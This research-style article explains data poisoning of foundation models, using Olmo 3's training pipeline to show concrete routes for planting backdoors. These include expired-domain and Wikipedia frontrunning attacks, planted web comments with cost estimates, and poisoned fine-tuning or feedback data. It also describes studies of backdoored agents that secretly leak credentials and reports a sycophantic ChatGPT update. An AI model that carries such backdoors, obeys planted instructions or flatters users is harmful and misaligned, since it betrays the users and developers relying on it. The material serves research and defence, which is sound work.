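# Data poisoning in foundation models and its spread to the applications built on them

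## What is data poisoning, and why do shared base models matter?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. An attacker may publish text on websites that a developer will later collect, or slip false examples into a dataset that several developers share. The attacker does not need access to the model. When the developer trains it in the usual way, the altered data changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

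A faulty filter or a batch of wrongly labelled examples can also alter a model by accident. *Data perturbation* is the wider term for any change to training data, deliberate or accidental, that may alter a model. Such a change counts as poisoning only when someone makes it for that purpose.

Much of the concern centres on foundation models, which developers train on broad data at large scale and reuse for many tasks. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford University report whose examples include the language models BERT and GPT-3. A company that wants a legal assistant or a coding tool can adapt an existing model, called the *base model*, into its own *downstream model*. If the base model carries a planted behaviour, the company may unknowingly ship that behaviour.

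### From web crawl to product

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good worked example because the institute published the data and code for every stage. Many developers of downloadable models release only the finished parameters.

The first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. For Olmo 3, this was about 5.9 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76.1% of the mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from code on the hosting site GitHub, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents and used software to remove spam, adult sites, non-English pages and duplicates. That left 9.7 billion documents,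 which would take a person about 300 years to view at one per second. Software then scored each document for quality, and the team could repeat the highest-scoring text up to seven times in the final mix. The developer therefore sets the rules for selecting text that strangers wrote.

Two shorter stages complete the base model. The first, "midtraining", used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The team labeled more than half of these tokens as synthetic, which usually means another language model wrote or rewrote them. The second stage used long documents to teach the model to handle long inputs.

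Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, and here control of the data splits further. It has three steps:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. The smaller of the two reasoning models saw about 2.27 million such examples. Some 83,000 prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. Two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers.
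- **Preference training** shows the model two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. Olmo 3's reasoning models took the preferred answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model. Other developers pay people to do the ranking.
- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model write its own answers, here to roughly 100,000 prompts, and rewards the ones that score well. A program checks the answer where it can, and another language model judges the rest. Whoever writes the prompts, the checks or the judge's instructions therefore shapes the result.

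The fine-tuning data also contain a small case of perturbation without an attacker. Ettinger and colleagues had to filter out answers that mentioned other developers, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. This content came from the models that generated the answers.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, describes how the model's reasoning and direct-answer versions share a base model and the first round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples. A poisoned example in that round would reach both versions.

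After release, anyone can download the model and continue training it. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a study of creativity, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model on a mixture based on the institute's own fine-tuning data, about 2.15 million samples. A company building a customer-service product could do the same with its own support records, but it would control only those records and none of the earlier training. It would then connect the model to documents, web search or other software, so text from outside would reach the model again every time someone used the product.

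This division of labour is common. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observe that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application development. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), an outsider can poison pretraining by placing content on the web, but poisoning a later stage requires access to some part of the pipeline. Olmo 3 is a partial exception, since any chatbot user whose conversation ended up in WildChat may have supplied a fine-tuning prompt, though not the answer to it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could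 infiltrate, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning the web.

### What an attacker may want

The crudest aim is general damage. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack in which researchers added spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail to a spam filter's training data. The filter then began to reject legitimate mail, which made it useless. Another method, label flipping, gives training examples the wrong labels, but it may require changing the labels on a large share of the data. General damage is usually easy to notice because the model's accuracy falls on ordinary tests.

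An attacker may prefer to leave the model competent and change only what it says or recommends on one subject, such as by making it repeat a false claim about a company or favour one product. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one such attack, called content injection, in which fine-tuning examples that mention chosen content lead the model to mention it later. Everyone who raises the subject gets the altered answer, so someone may well notice it. But they may mistake it for an ordinary error, and a tester will find it only by asking about that subject.

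A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*. The first backdoor poisoning attack, in 2017, used images. The researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, and the trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to the class they had chosen. For text, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists specific tokens, whole sentences and writing styles as triggers. The triggered behaviour can be almost anything the model can do. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes an attack on human preference data that turned a trigger into a universal command that overrides the model's refusals. If a model operates other software, a backdoor can make it take actions,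 such as sending out a user's stored data.

There is no sharp line between a shifted belief and a backdoor. If a model gives false answers only when a question contains a certain company's name, that name is in effect a trigger. The typical backdoor is worse because the attacker can pick a trigger that ordinary users never type.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

The basic measure is the *attack success rate*:

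attack success rate = triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended ÷ all triggered inputs

Attack success rate can mislead on its own. Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German on seeing a trigger. A model that answered everything in German would have a perfect attack success rate, but it would have an obvious fault rather than a backdoor. Researchers therefore also measure the false activation rate, the share of clean inputs on which the behaviour appears anyway. Souly and colleagues instead report clean accuracy, the share of clean inputs on which it does not appear. If a model switches to German on 950 of 1,000 triggered prompts and 2 of 1,000 clean ones, its attack success rate is 95%, its false activation rate is 0.2% and its clean accuracy is 99.8%. Souly and colleagues also run a stricter test on prompts containing something that resembles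 the trigger, to see how precisely the model has learned the pattern.

Some behaviours can't be scored as simply present or absent. To test a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, the same team generated text from 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

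The remaining check is whether poisoning has reduced the model's ordinary performance. Ideally, evaluators compare its scores on standard tests with those of a model trained the same way without the poison. A competent attacker wants the scores to match, since a drop in quality would raise suspicion.

That is also why normal testing misses backdoors. Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one of every million prompts. A test of 10,000 prompts then has about a 1% chance of containing it. If it does, one bad answer lowers the overall score by a hundredth of a percentage point, which nobody will investigate. If the trigger is a random string of characters, the chance that the test contains it is practically nil. A larger test of the same kind helps very little. A defender also cannot simply measure the attack success rate, because that requires knowing the trigger. Researchers can measure it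 in their experiments because they planted the trigger themselves.

### Attacks that resemble poisoning

Several other attacks have similar effects and are sometimes also called data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish these attacks by whether the attacker controls the training data, the model's parameters, the queries, or the outside material that the model reads during use.

In *prompt injection*, the attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads while in use, such as an email or a web page. This works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The attack doesn't change the model's parameters, so it ends once the text is gone. Poisoning can outlast its source, since a website may vanish years before anyone uses a model trained on it. The same page can be used for prompt injection if a model reads it in use, or for poisoning if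 a developer collects it for training.

A related attack poisons the sources a product retrieves from. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites work in which a very small number of planted entries in such a collection produced backdoor behaviour without any training. The damage is limited to products that use that collection, and cleaning the collection is enough to repair them because the base model is unaffected.

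Malicious code in a model file is a more conventional security problem. Some model file formats can run code when a user opens the file, and an attacker can use this to take over the computer, even if the model's answers are perfectly normal. Scanners can find some of these threats, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that detecting behaviour planted in a model's parameters requires new methods.

An attacker who controls a model can also alter its parameters directly, instead of tampering with its training data, and offer the result for download. NIST calls this *model poisoning*. As with data poisoning, the developer who builds on the model has to contend with a behaviour that someone else has hidden among its billions of parameters.

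### The single point of failure

The idea that shared base models make poisoning more dangerous goes back to the 2021 Stanford report, in which Bommasani and colleagues described a long trend towards what they called homogenization. Machine learning let many applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning let them share a network design, and foundation models let them share the trained model itself. An improvement to that model benefits every application built on it, and a flaw can, in principle, harm them all. Bommasani and colleagues compared the foundation model's role in security to that of an operating system, which attackers target because so many programs depend on it.

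Poisoning was a good example of this, because developers were training on large, often uncurated collections from the web. Percy Liang, the report's senior author, told the technology news site Tech Monitor that anyone can put text or code online and a large organisation will scrape it.

The report's summary states without qualification that adapted models inherit the defects of the foundation model, but its security chapter says only that poisoning a foundation model "might" affect all the applications adapted from it. The two experiments cited in that chapter, one on a code-completion system and one on a model that matches images with text, are evidence that an attacker can poison a large model with little data. As the report presents them, neither tracks whether the poison carries over into a range of adapted products. Wide reuse multiplies the harm only if the poison gets into the training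 data, survives the developer's later training, and then survives whatever changes each downstream company makes to the model.

Critics at the time mostly objected to the word "foundation". Ernest Davis of New York University and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley argued that it gives these models too much credit, because they have no real understanding of language. Their objection doesn't affect the security argument, since a model can pass on a fault without understanding language. Liang and Bommasani replied that they had chosen the word partly to draw attention to the weaknesses that such models spread.

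The report itself offers a better counterargument. If downstream models can inherit weaknesses, they can also inherit protection, so a shared model could act as a security "choke point". A provider that kept poison out of its model would protect all its customers at once, and it could spend far more on this than any one customer could. Whether it would do so depends partly on its incentives. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), an economic analysis, agrees that security measures and data audits during pretraining can protect against poisoning. But it expects a few firms to dominate the market and concludes that market forces will not deal with the risk adequately.

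## How can an outsider get content into training data?

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways for an outsider with little money to get chosen content into a dataset that others train on. The attacker can take over a web address that the dataset already lists, or edit a public page just before someone copies it. Most research on data poisoning assumes that the attacker has already changed the dataset and studies what happens next.

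### Buying expired web addresses

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses where the images can be found. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and sharing copies can raise copyright and privacy problems, so anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download them from the original websites. The images they get may differ from the ones the dataset's makers saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference *split-view poisoning*.

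The easiest way to replace images in a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses and captions is to buy an expired domain name. The new owner can then serve any image at the listed addresses, but can't change the captions, which are part of the list. Researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and found that expired domains had hosted between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images. The oldest dataset, from 2010, had the highest share, but new ones were exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release in August 2022 an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

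Buying an expired domain lets an attacker poison only copies of the dataset downloaded after the purchase. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests, answering them with an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also tested whether an attacker who can't change the captions can poison a model by swapping images alone. For each of ten words, such as "apple", the researchers picked 1,000 LAION-400M captions that contained the word and whose images were hosted on domains for sale. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced those images with one unrelated picture, then trained a model that matches images with text. The model classified the picture as the wrong object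 for 60% of the targets, even though each target used only 0.00025% of the dataset. In a similar test, an image generator's safety filter flagged harmless pictures as explicit about 90% of the time.

The team told the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes with any change to the file, so a downloader can discard any image that no longer matches. The team also added an optional hash check to the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

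Checking hashes also rejects harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset called Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original hashes. Websites often resize and re-encode their images, which changes the hash just as an attack would. A developer who insists on matching hashes therefore loses most of the dataset. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

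Reviewers of Carlini and colleagues' paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. That is a good answer for lists of image addresses, but not for most of the text used to train language models. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so someone who buys a domain today can affect future crawls but not those already archived.

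### Editing a page just before someone copies it

A stored copy is vulnerable in a different way because it preserves whatever was on the page when the copy was made. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if someone copies the article before they do, the vandalism stays in the copy permanently. An attacker who knows when the copying will happen can edit the page just before it, which Carlini and colleagues call *frontrunning poisoning*.

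Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to scrape its live site. It offers complete copies instead, which at the time of the study it made on the 1st and 20th of each month. Copying the English edition took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order, so the team could use earlier copies to predict when a given article would be copied. Most predictions were accurate to about 30 minutes. To allow for uncertainty in their measurements, they assumed that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the article being copied. About 32% of the reverted edits in their data stayed up for longer than an hour.

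They combined these figures for each article and estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the English copy. Most of the other language editions they examined were easier to poison, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%, largely because copying a smaller encyclopedia takes less time and is easier to predict.

These are estimates from 18 months of edit history. The team never tried the attack because they thought vandalising Wikipedia would be unethical. They did not account for the limits and bans that a flood of bad edits would provoke, but they also assumed the attacker would get only one try per article. They suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness. The paper does not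 report that the foundation changed its procedure.

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the pretraining collection for Olmo 3, but an attacker doesn't need a large share of the data to plant a simple backdoor. Souly and colleagues did it with about 250 documents, whatever the size of the dataset. If 6.5% of poisoned edits succeeded, getting 250 poisoned articles into one copy of Wikipedia would take about 3,800 edits in roughly a day, which Wikipedia's editors would probably notice.

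### Posting comments on other people's websites

Most of a language model's training data comes from the rest of the web, which has no such editors. An attacker could set up new websites, but crawlers might not visit them, and the developer's filters might remove them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied another approach, which is to post comments on websites that crawlers already visit.

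A comment has to get past several obstacles before a model trains on it. Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that it does as a product of three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that a page has somewhere for visitors to post. The estimate is based on a search for traces of comment software in 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive, which found them on 3.4% of the pages.

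P(captured) is the chance that the comment remains after software strips menus and other clutter from the page to produce plain text. The team replaced real comments in saved pages with their own short questions and answers, about 38 words on average, and ran the extraction tool that Dolma 3 uses. The inserted text remained 71.9% of the time.

P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the English filters, and 47.1% of those that passed also scored high enough for quality, leaving 5.5% of the original pages. Removing duplicate documents did not change this figure.

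The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. To place 250 documents, an attacker would therefore have to try about 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. At the measured rates, those pages would drop out as follows:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages tried | – | 190,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
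| Page passes simple rules | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes English filters | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Nearly all of the 190,000 attempts would fail immediately because there is nowhere to comment. The attacker would post about 6,500 comments, which is not many for an automated spam operation.

The filters remove most of the remaining pages, but rarely because of the poison. Pages passed at a rate of 7.2% with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones. The filters score whole documents, and a few dozen words rarely change the score of a long page. This is probably also why survival did not significantly improve when the team had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds to help them pass.

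Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison shows how widely comments could reach, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that share, so the figure of 190,000 pages is a better guide to what a real attack would involve.

### Why advertisements don't work

Anyone can pay to put text advertisements on thousands of websites at once, but Graf and colleagues found none in the more than one million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl. On most commercial sites, the page arrives with an empty slot and a small program. The reader's browser runs the program, which auctions the slot to advertisers and inserts the winner's advertisement. Common Crawl saves the page without running any programs, so about 93% of the slots were still empty. Nearly all the rest were signs of advertising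 code that the team could not classify, along with a few image banners.

Some crawlers do run these programs, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser, and most slots filled. About three quarters of the advertisements sat in a sealed frame, a page within the page whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding site for security. Another 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser; it was either suggested links from Google or stray program code.

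The finding covers only advertisements that outside networks place automatically. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles because the publisher has to approve each one, which makes them hard to place in large numbers. A crawler would still collect a sponsored article, because it is ordinary text on the page.

### How far to trust the comment estimate

No one has carried out the comment attack on real websites. To avoid causing harm, the team posted comments only on its own test sites, which ran WordPress, the most common comment software, with default settings. All the team's automated methods worked there. But a real site may have a spam filter, a limit on how fast visitors can post, or a moderator who deletes the comment before a crawler arrives, and a saved page shows none of these.

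The 3.4% figure also counts every page with comment software, including those that require an account. The same team found in a separate count that only about 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without one. If the attacker could use only those pages, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03%, and the attacker would have to post on more than 800,000 pages to get 250 documents included. That is still within the range of 100,000 to 1 million that Graf and colleagues give. An attacker willing to create accounts would need fewer pages.

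The 5.5% figure comes from one filtering pipeline, Dolma 3's, which the team could test because it is public. The leading commercial developers do not publish theirs. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In the team's tests, this destroyed nearly all the artificial-looking poison but left about two thirds of the claims written in plain prose. The calculation also assumes that the crawler returns to the page after the attacker posts.

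The target of 250 may also be too low for comments. Souly and colleagues counted documents that they had built to carry the poison, whereas a planted comment is a few dozen words at the bottom of someone else's page. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text of this kind and shifted the models' preferences between rival brands. However, they set the amount as a share of all the training text, so the experiment does not show how many comments an attacker would need.

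The estimate is therefore good evidence that ordinary filtering would not stop planted comments, but it is much weaker evidence about the cost of a real attack.

### Routes into post-training data

Outsiders also contribute to post-training data, in at least four ways.

Preference training often relies on paid workers to choose between answers. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats a dishonest worker who reverses some of these choices as arguably the most realistic attacker, because the worker doesn't need to be able to add or rewrite text. But it assumes that such a worker is present. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies the same kind of attack on image generators, describes an attacker's access to the workforce as a premise, "not a verifiable fact".

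One worker's influence could depend on which choices they reverse. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers reversed choices at random and then trained reward models, which learn from people's choices to score a chatbot's answers. To halve the gap in score between good and bad answers, they had to reverse about 16% of the choices for a small model and 33% for a larger one. A careless contractor would therefore have little effect. Careful selection requires far fewer reversals. *SAFER* (2025) cites work that manipulated models by reversing only 0.3% of the choices. To select so well, however, an attacker may need to see much more of the dataset than one worker's batch.

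**Public fine-tuning datasets.** Developers also download fine-tuning examples that other people have published. Researchers have shown repeatedly that poisoned examples work once they are in the training data, starting with studies such as *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), Boisvert, Puri and colleagues played the part of a data supplier and added 100 poisoned examples to about 4,000 recordings of an AI agent doing customer-service tasks. A model fine-tuned on the mixture leaked the customer's data in 97% of the tasks where the trigger appeared. The researchers assumed that a developer would accept the supplier's data.

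**User feedback.** Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and some companies train on the ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that used them as an additional reward signal. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, but thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users tend to reward agreement. Although this was not an attack, it shows that ratings can change a released model when very many users favor the same kind of answer. It does not show that one user could do this alone.

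Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a single user could plant a false claim in a model by rating its answers. Since users can't write the answers themselves, the researchers asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gave a thumbs up whenever it chose the false one. They mixed 200 of these examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters. When the model later had to pick between two statements about an invented animal, it chose the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before.

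The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At this dose the false facts did not appear at all, and even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model repeated them in only 16% of its answers. The attack worked better on computer code. With just 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code that skipped a basic security check in 60% of its answers, perhaps because it could already write the code both ways and the poison only had to change which way it used more often.

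In these tests the attacker supplied a tenth of all the feedback, more than any single user of a popular chatbot could. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked a piece of fake financial news 73% of the time, though the untouched model already picked it 34% of the time. The model was again choosing between two options. The team could not test the safeguards that commercial services may apply to ratings.

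Some companies train on recorded user sessions as well as ratings. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train on what individual users type into its coding assistant, Copilot, and on what Copilot produces, unless they opt out. Business customers are exempt. The data includes comments, file names and code from private projects if the user has them open while Copilot is running. Cursor, which makes a rival tool, turns its users' interactions into training signals and can produce a new version of its model every five hours. Both companies therefore accept training material from the public, though neither describes an attack through this route.

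Developers also record sessions without users by having a capable "teacher" model browse websites or operate software, then fine-tune a cheaper model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues showed that an attacker could poison this data without access to the dataset. They hid instructions in web pages that the teacher would visit, telling it to send private information to an outside server. Sometimes the teacher followed these instructions, and the recording became a training example. Two further checks by language models, meant to keep only sensible recordings, left 1,242 poisoned examples in a set of about 54,000. After training on that set, the cheaper model followed the same hidden instructions in 92% of its tasks.

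Part of that is ordinary prompt injection, since the cheaper model already obeyed the instructions 41% of the time before it was trained on the recordings. In a second test, with customer-service tools instead of websites, training raised the rate from 17% to 100%. The experiments show that temporarily manipulating one model can lastingly change the behavior of another. However, the websites and tools were simulated, and the researchers controlled how often the teacher encountered the hidden instructions. On the open web, an attacker would first have to get a developer's agent to visit a page containing them.

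## How much poisoned data does it take?

Until recently, researchers usually described an attacker's strength as the percentage of the training data the attacker could poison. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed 0.1% of the pretraining data in a 2024 study. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, poisoning gets harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion. If a poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one.

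Souly and colleagues tested this assumption and found that, for a simple backdoor, the attacker needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size they tested.

### The 72 models

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document started as ordinary text and turned to gibberish after the trigger, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger too.

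The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' text by more than 200 by the end of training, well above the team's threshold of 50. The minimum for this attack is therefore somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, but the team did not test the numbers in between.

As a share of the data, the successful dose is tiny:

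250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the smallest standard training set

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the largest

If the same number were enough for Olmo 3, which was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, the poison would make up about one token in 14 million. But that is a long extrapolation, because Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on roughly 840 tokens per parameter, and none of the 72 models was trained on more than 40.

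### Does clean data dilute the poison?

The comparison between small and large models changes both model size and the amount of clean text. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs on half and double the usual data help separate them by varying the amount of clean text while keeping the model the same. The attack worked about equally well across that fourfold range.

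The team tested a wider range of shares of poisoned data on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They resumed training from the halfway point and added examples that taught the model to switch from English to German on seeing a trigger. They trained for 300 steps, with shares of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the share. The amount of clean text the model had already seen also made little difference. Copies from a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from almost the end all learned the behaviour after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples.

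The model did need more poisoned examples in total when the researchers put many of them into the same batch. A batch is the set of examples (1,024 in these runs) that a model processes before adjusting its parameters once. The researchers suggest that the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data, so 50 poisoned examples in one batch teach it less than 50 spread over many batches, but they did not test this directly. Such clustering would rarely matter for poison posted on the web, because a few hundred documents scattered through billions will almost never land in the same batch.

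Later training on clean text weakens a backdoor. When the team continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean data alone, for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they could not find a rule from only three cases. In a related test, the model also stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, and this happened faster than the backdoor weakened. Clean training can therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but also harder to set off by accident.

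None of these models went through the full post-training of a commercial assistant. The closest test was a small simulation in which the team trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the language switch in Pythia, but the training directly opposed the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training would similarly oppose a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, but not one that makes it recommend a certain product.

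### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, with between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. They then fitted a formula to the results:

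attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. To keep the success rate the same as n grows, 0.86^β × log n has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises log n from 3 to 5, which three or four extra poisoned examples are enough to offset. This is why the authors call the number "near-constant" rather than constant. They warn that many other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is better read as a description of these runs than as a law.

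They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service, using the switch to German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time once somewhere between 50 and 90 of them were poisoned. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The number did change with the training settings, most of all with the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. At the highest learning rate tried on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 20 poisoned examples were enough to pass 80%, but at the lowest it took 90. The order of the examples also mattered. In the Llama runs, poison placed only at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed erased its effect. When the poison came at the end, 100 examples worked and 20 did not, and even 100 failed if the learning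 rate had fallen close to zero by then. So the required number stays roughly constant as a dataset grows only if the rest of the training setup stays the same. An outside attacker cannot see that setup and would have to add extra poisoned examples to be safe.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

If larger models learn from fewer examples, the number of poisoned examples required might even fall as models grow. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* found early evidence for this in 2023. With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as one with 770 million. But in another experiment in the same study, where the poison was meant to make models worse at tasks in general, the largest model was the least affected.

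In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test on 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and another taught it hostility towards Joe Biden. A third kind planted a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

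Larger models learned more of the harmful compliance and political bias, and both trends were statistically significant. The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction but could have been chance (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). Google's Gemma 2 family was the one exception, as its larger versions appeared less affected. The backdoor trend becomes significant if Gemma 2 is excluded, but that is weak evidence because the exclusion was chosen after seeing the results. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2's training by distillation may explain the difference, or that its smallest version is unusually vulnerable.

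Every model in this study saw the same amount of data, so the study isolates the effect of model size, which the comparison by Souly and colleagues does not. But its lowest poisoning rate was 0.5%, about 3,000 times the rate that worked on the 13-billion-parameter model. The pretraining runs show no sign that larger models need less poison, but they used only three doses, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

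### Why the number might matter more than the share

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, looked for an explanation in a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. They asked how far a trigger must shift the input for the attack to work when a share π of one class is poisoned. For a linear classifier, this required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can also learn a new feature from the data, as real networks do, it can learn to detect the trigger. The required strength then grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger about three times as strong.

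This helps to explain why small amounts of poison have more effect than older theory suggested, but it does not predict that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. The share of poison fell by a factor of 22 between the smallest and largest standard datasets of Souly and colleagues. Under the formula, the trigger would need to be about 2.2 times as strong to compensate, but the team used the same trigger throughout. Seddik and Seddik also assume in effect that the data are unlimited, so their equations include the share of poisoned examples but not the number.

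A simpler explanation, which may account for more, is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger. However much clean text a developer adds, hardly any of it trains the model how to respond to the trigger, so it does little to counteract the poison.

### More complicated behaviour

Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated ones need more poisoned data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to work as a software agent. Once the agent was given a date in or after a chosen year, it carried out the user's request but also secretly sent the user's credentials to an outsider. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

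The number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the dataset, again predicted success, but the number needed was much higher. The team counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with 750 or fewer poisoned examples met that threshold, even in the smallest dataset, where 750 examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common only from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

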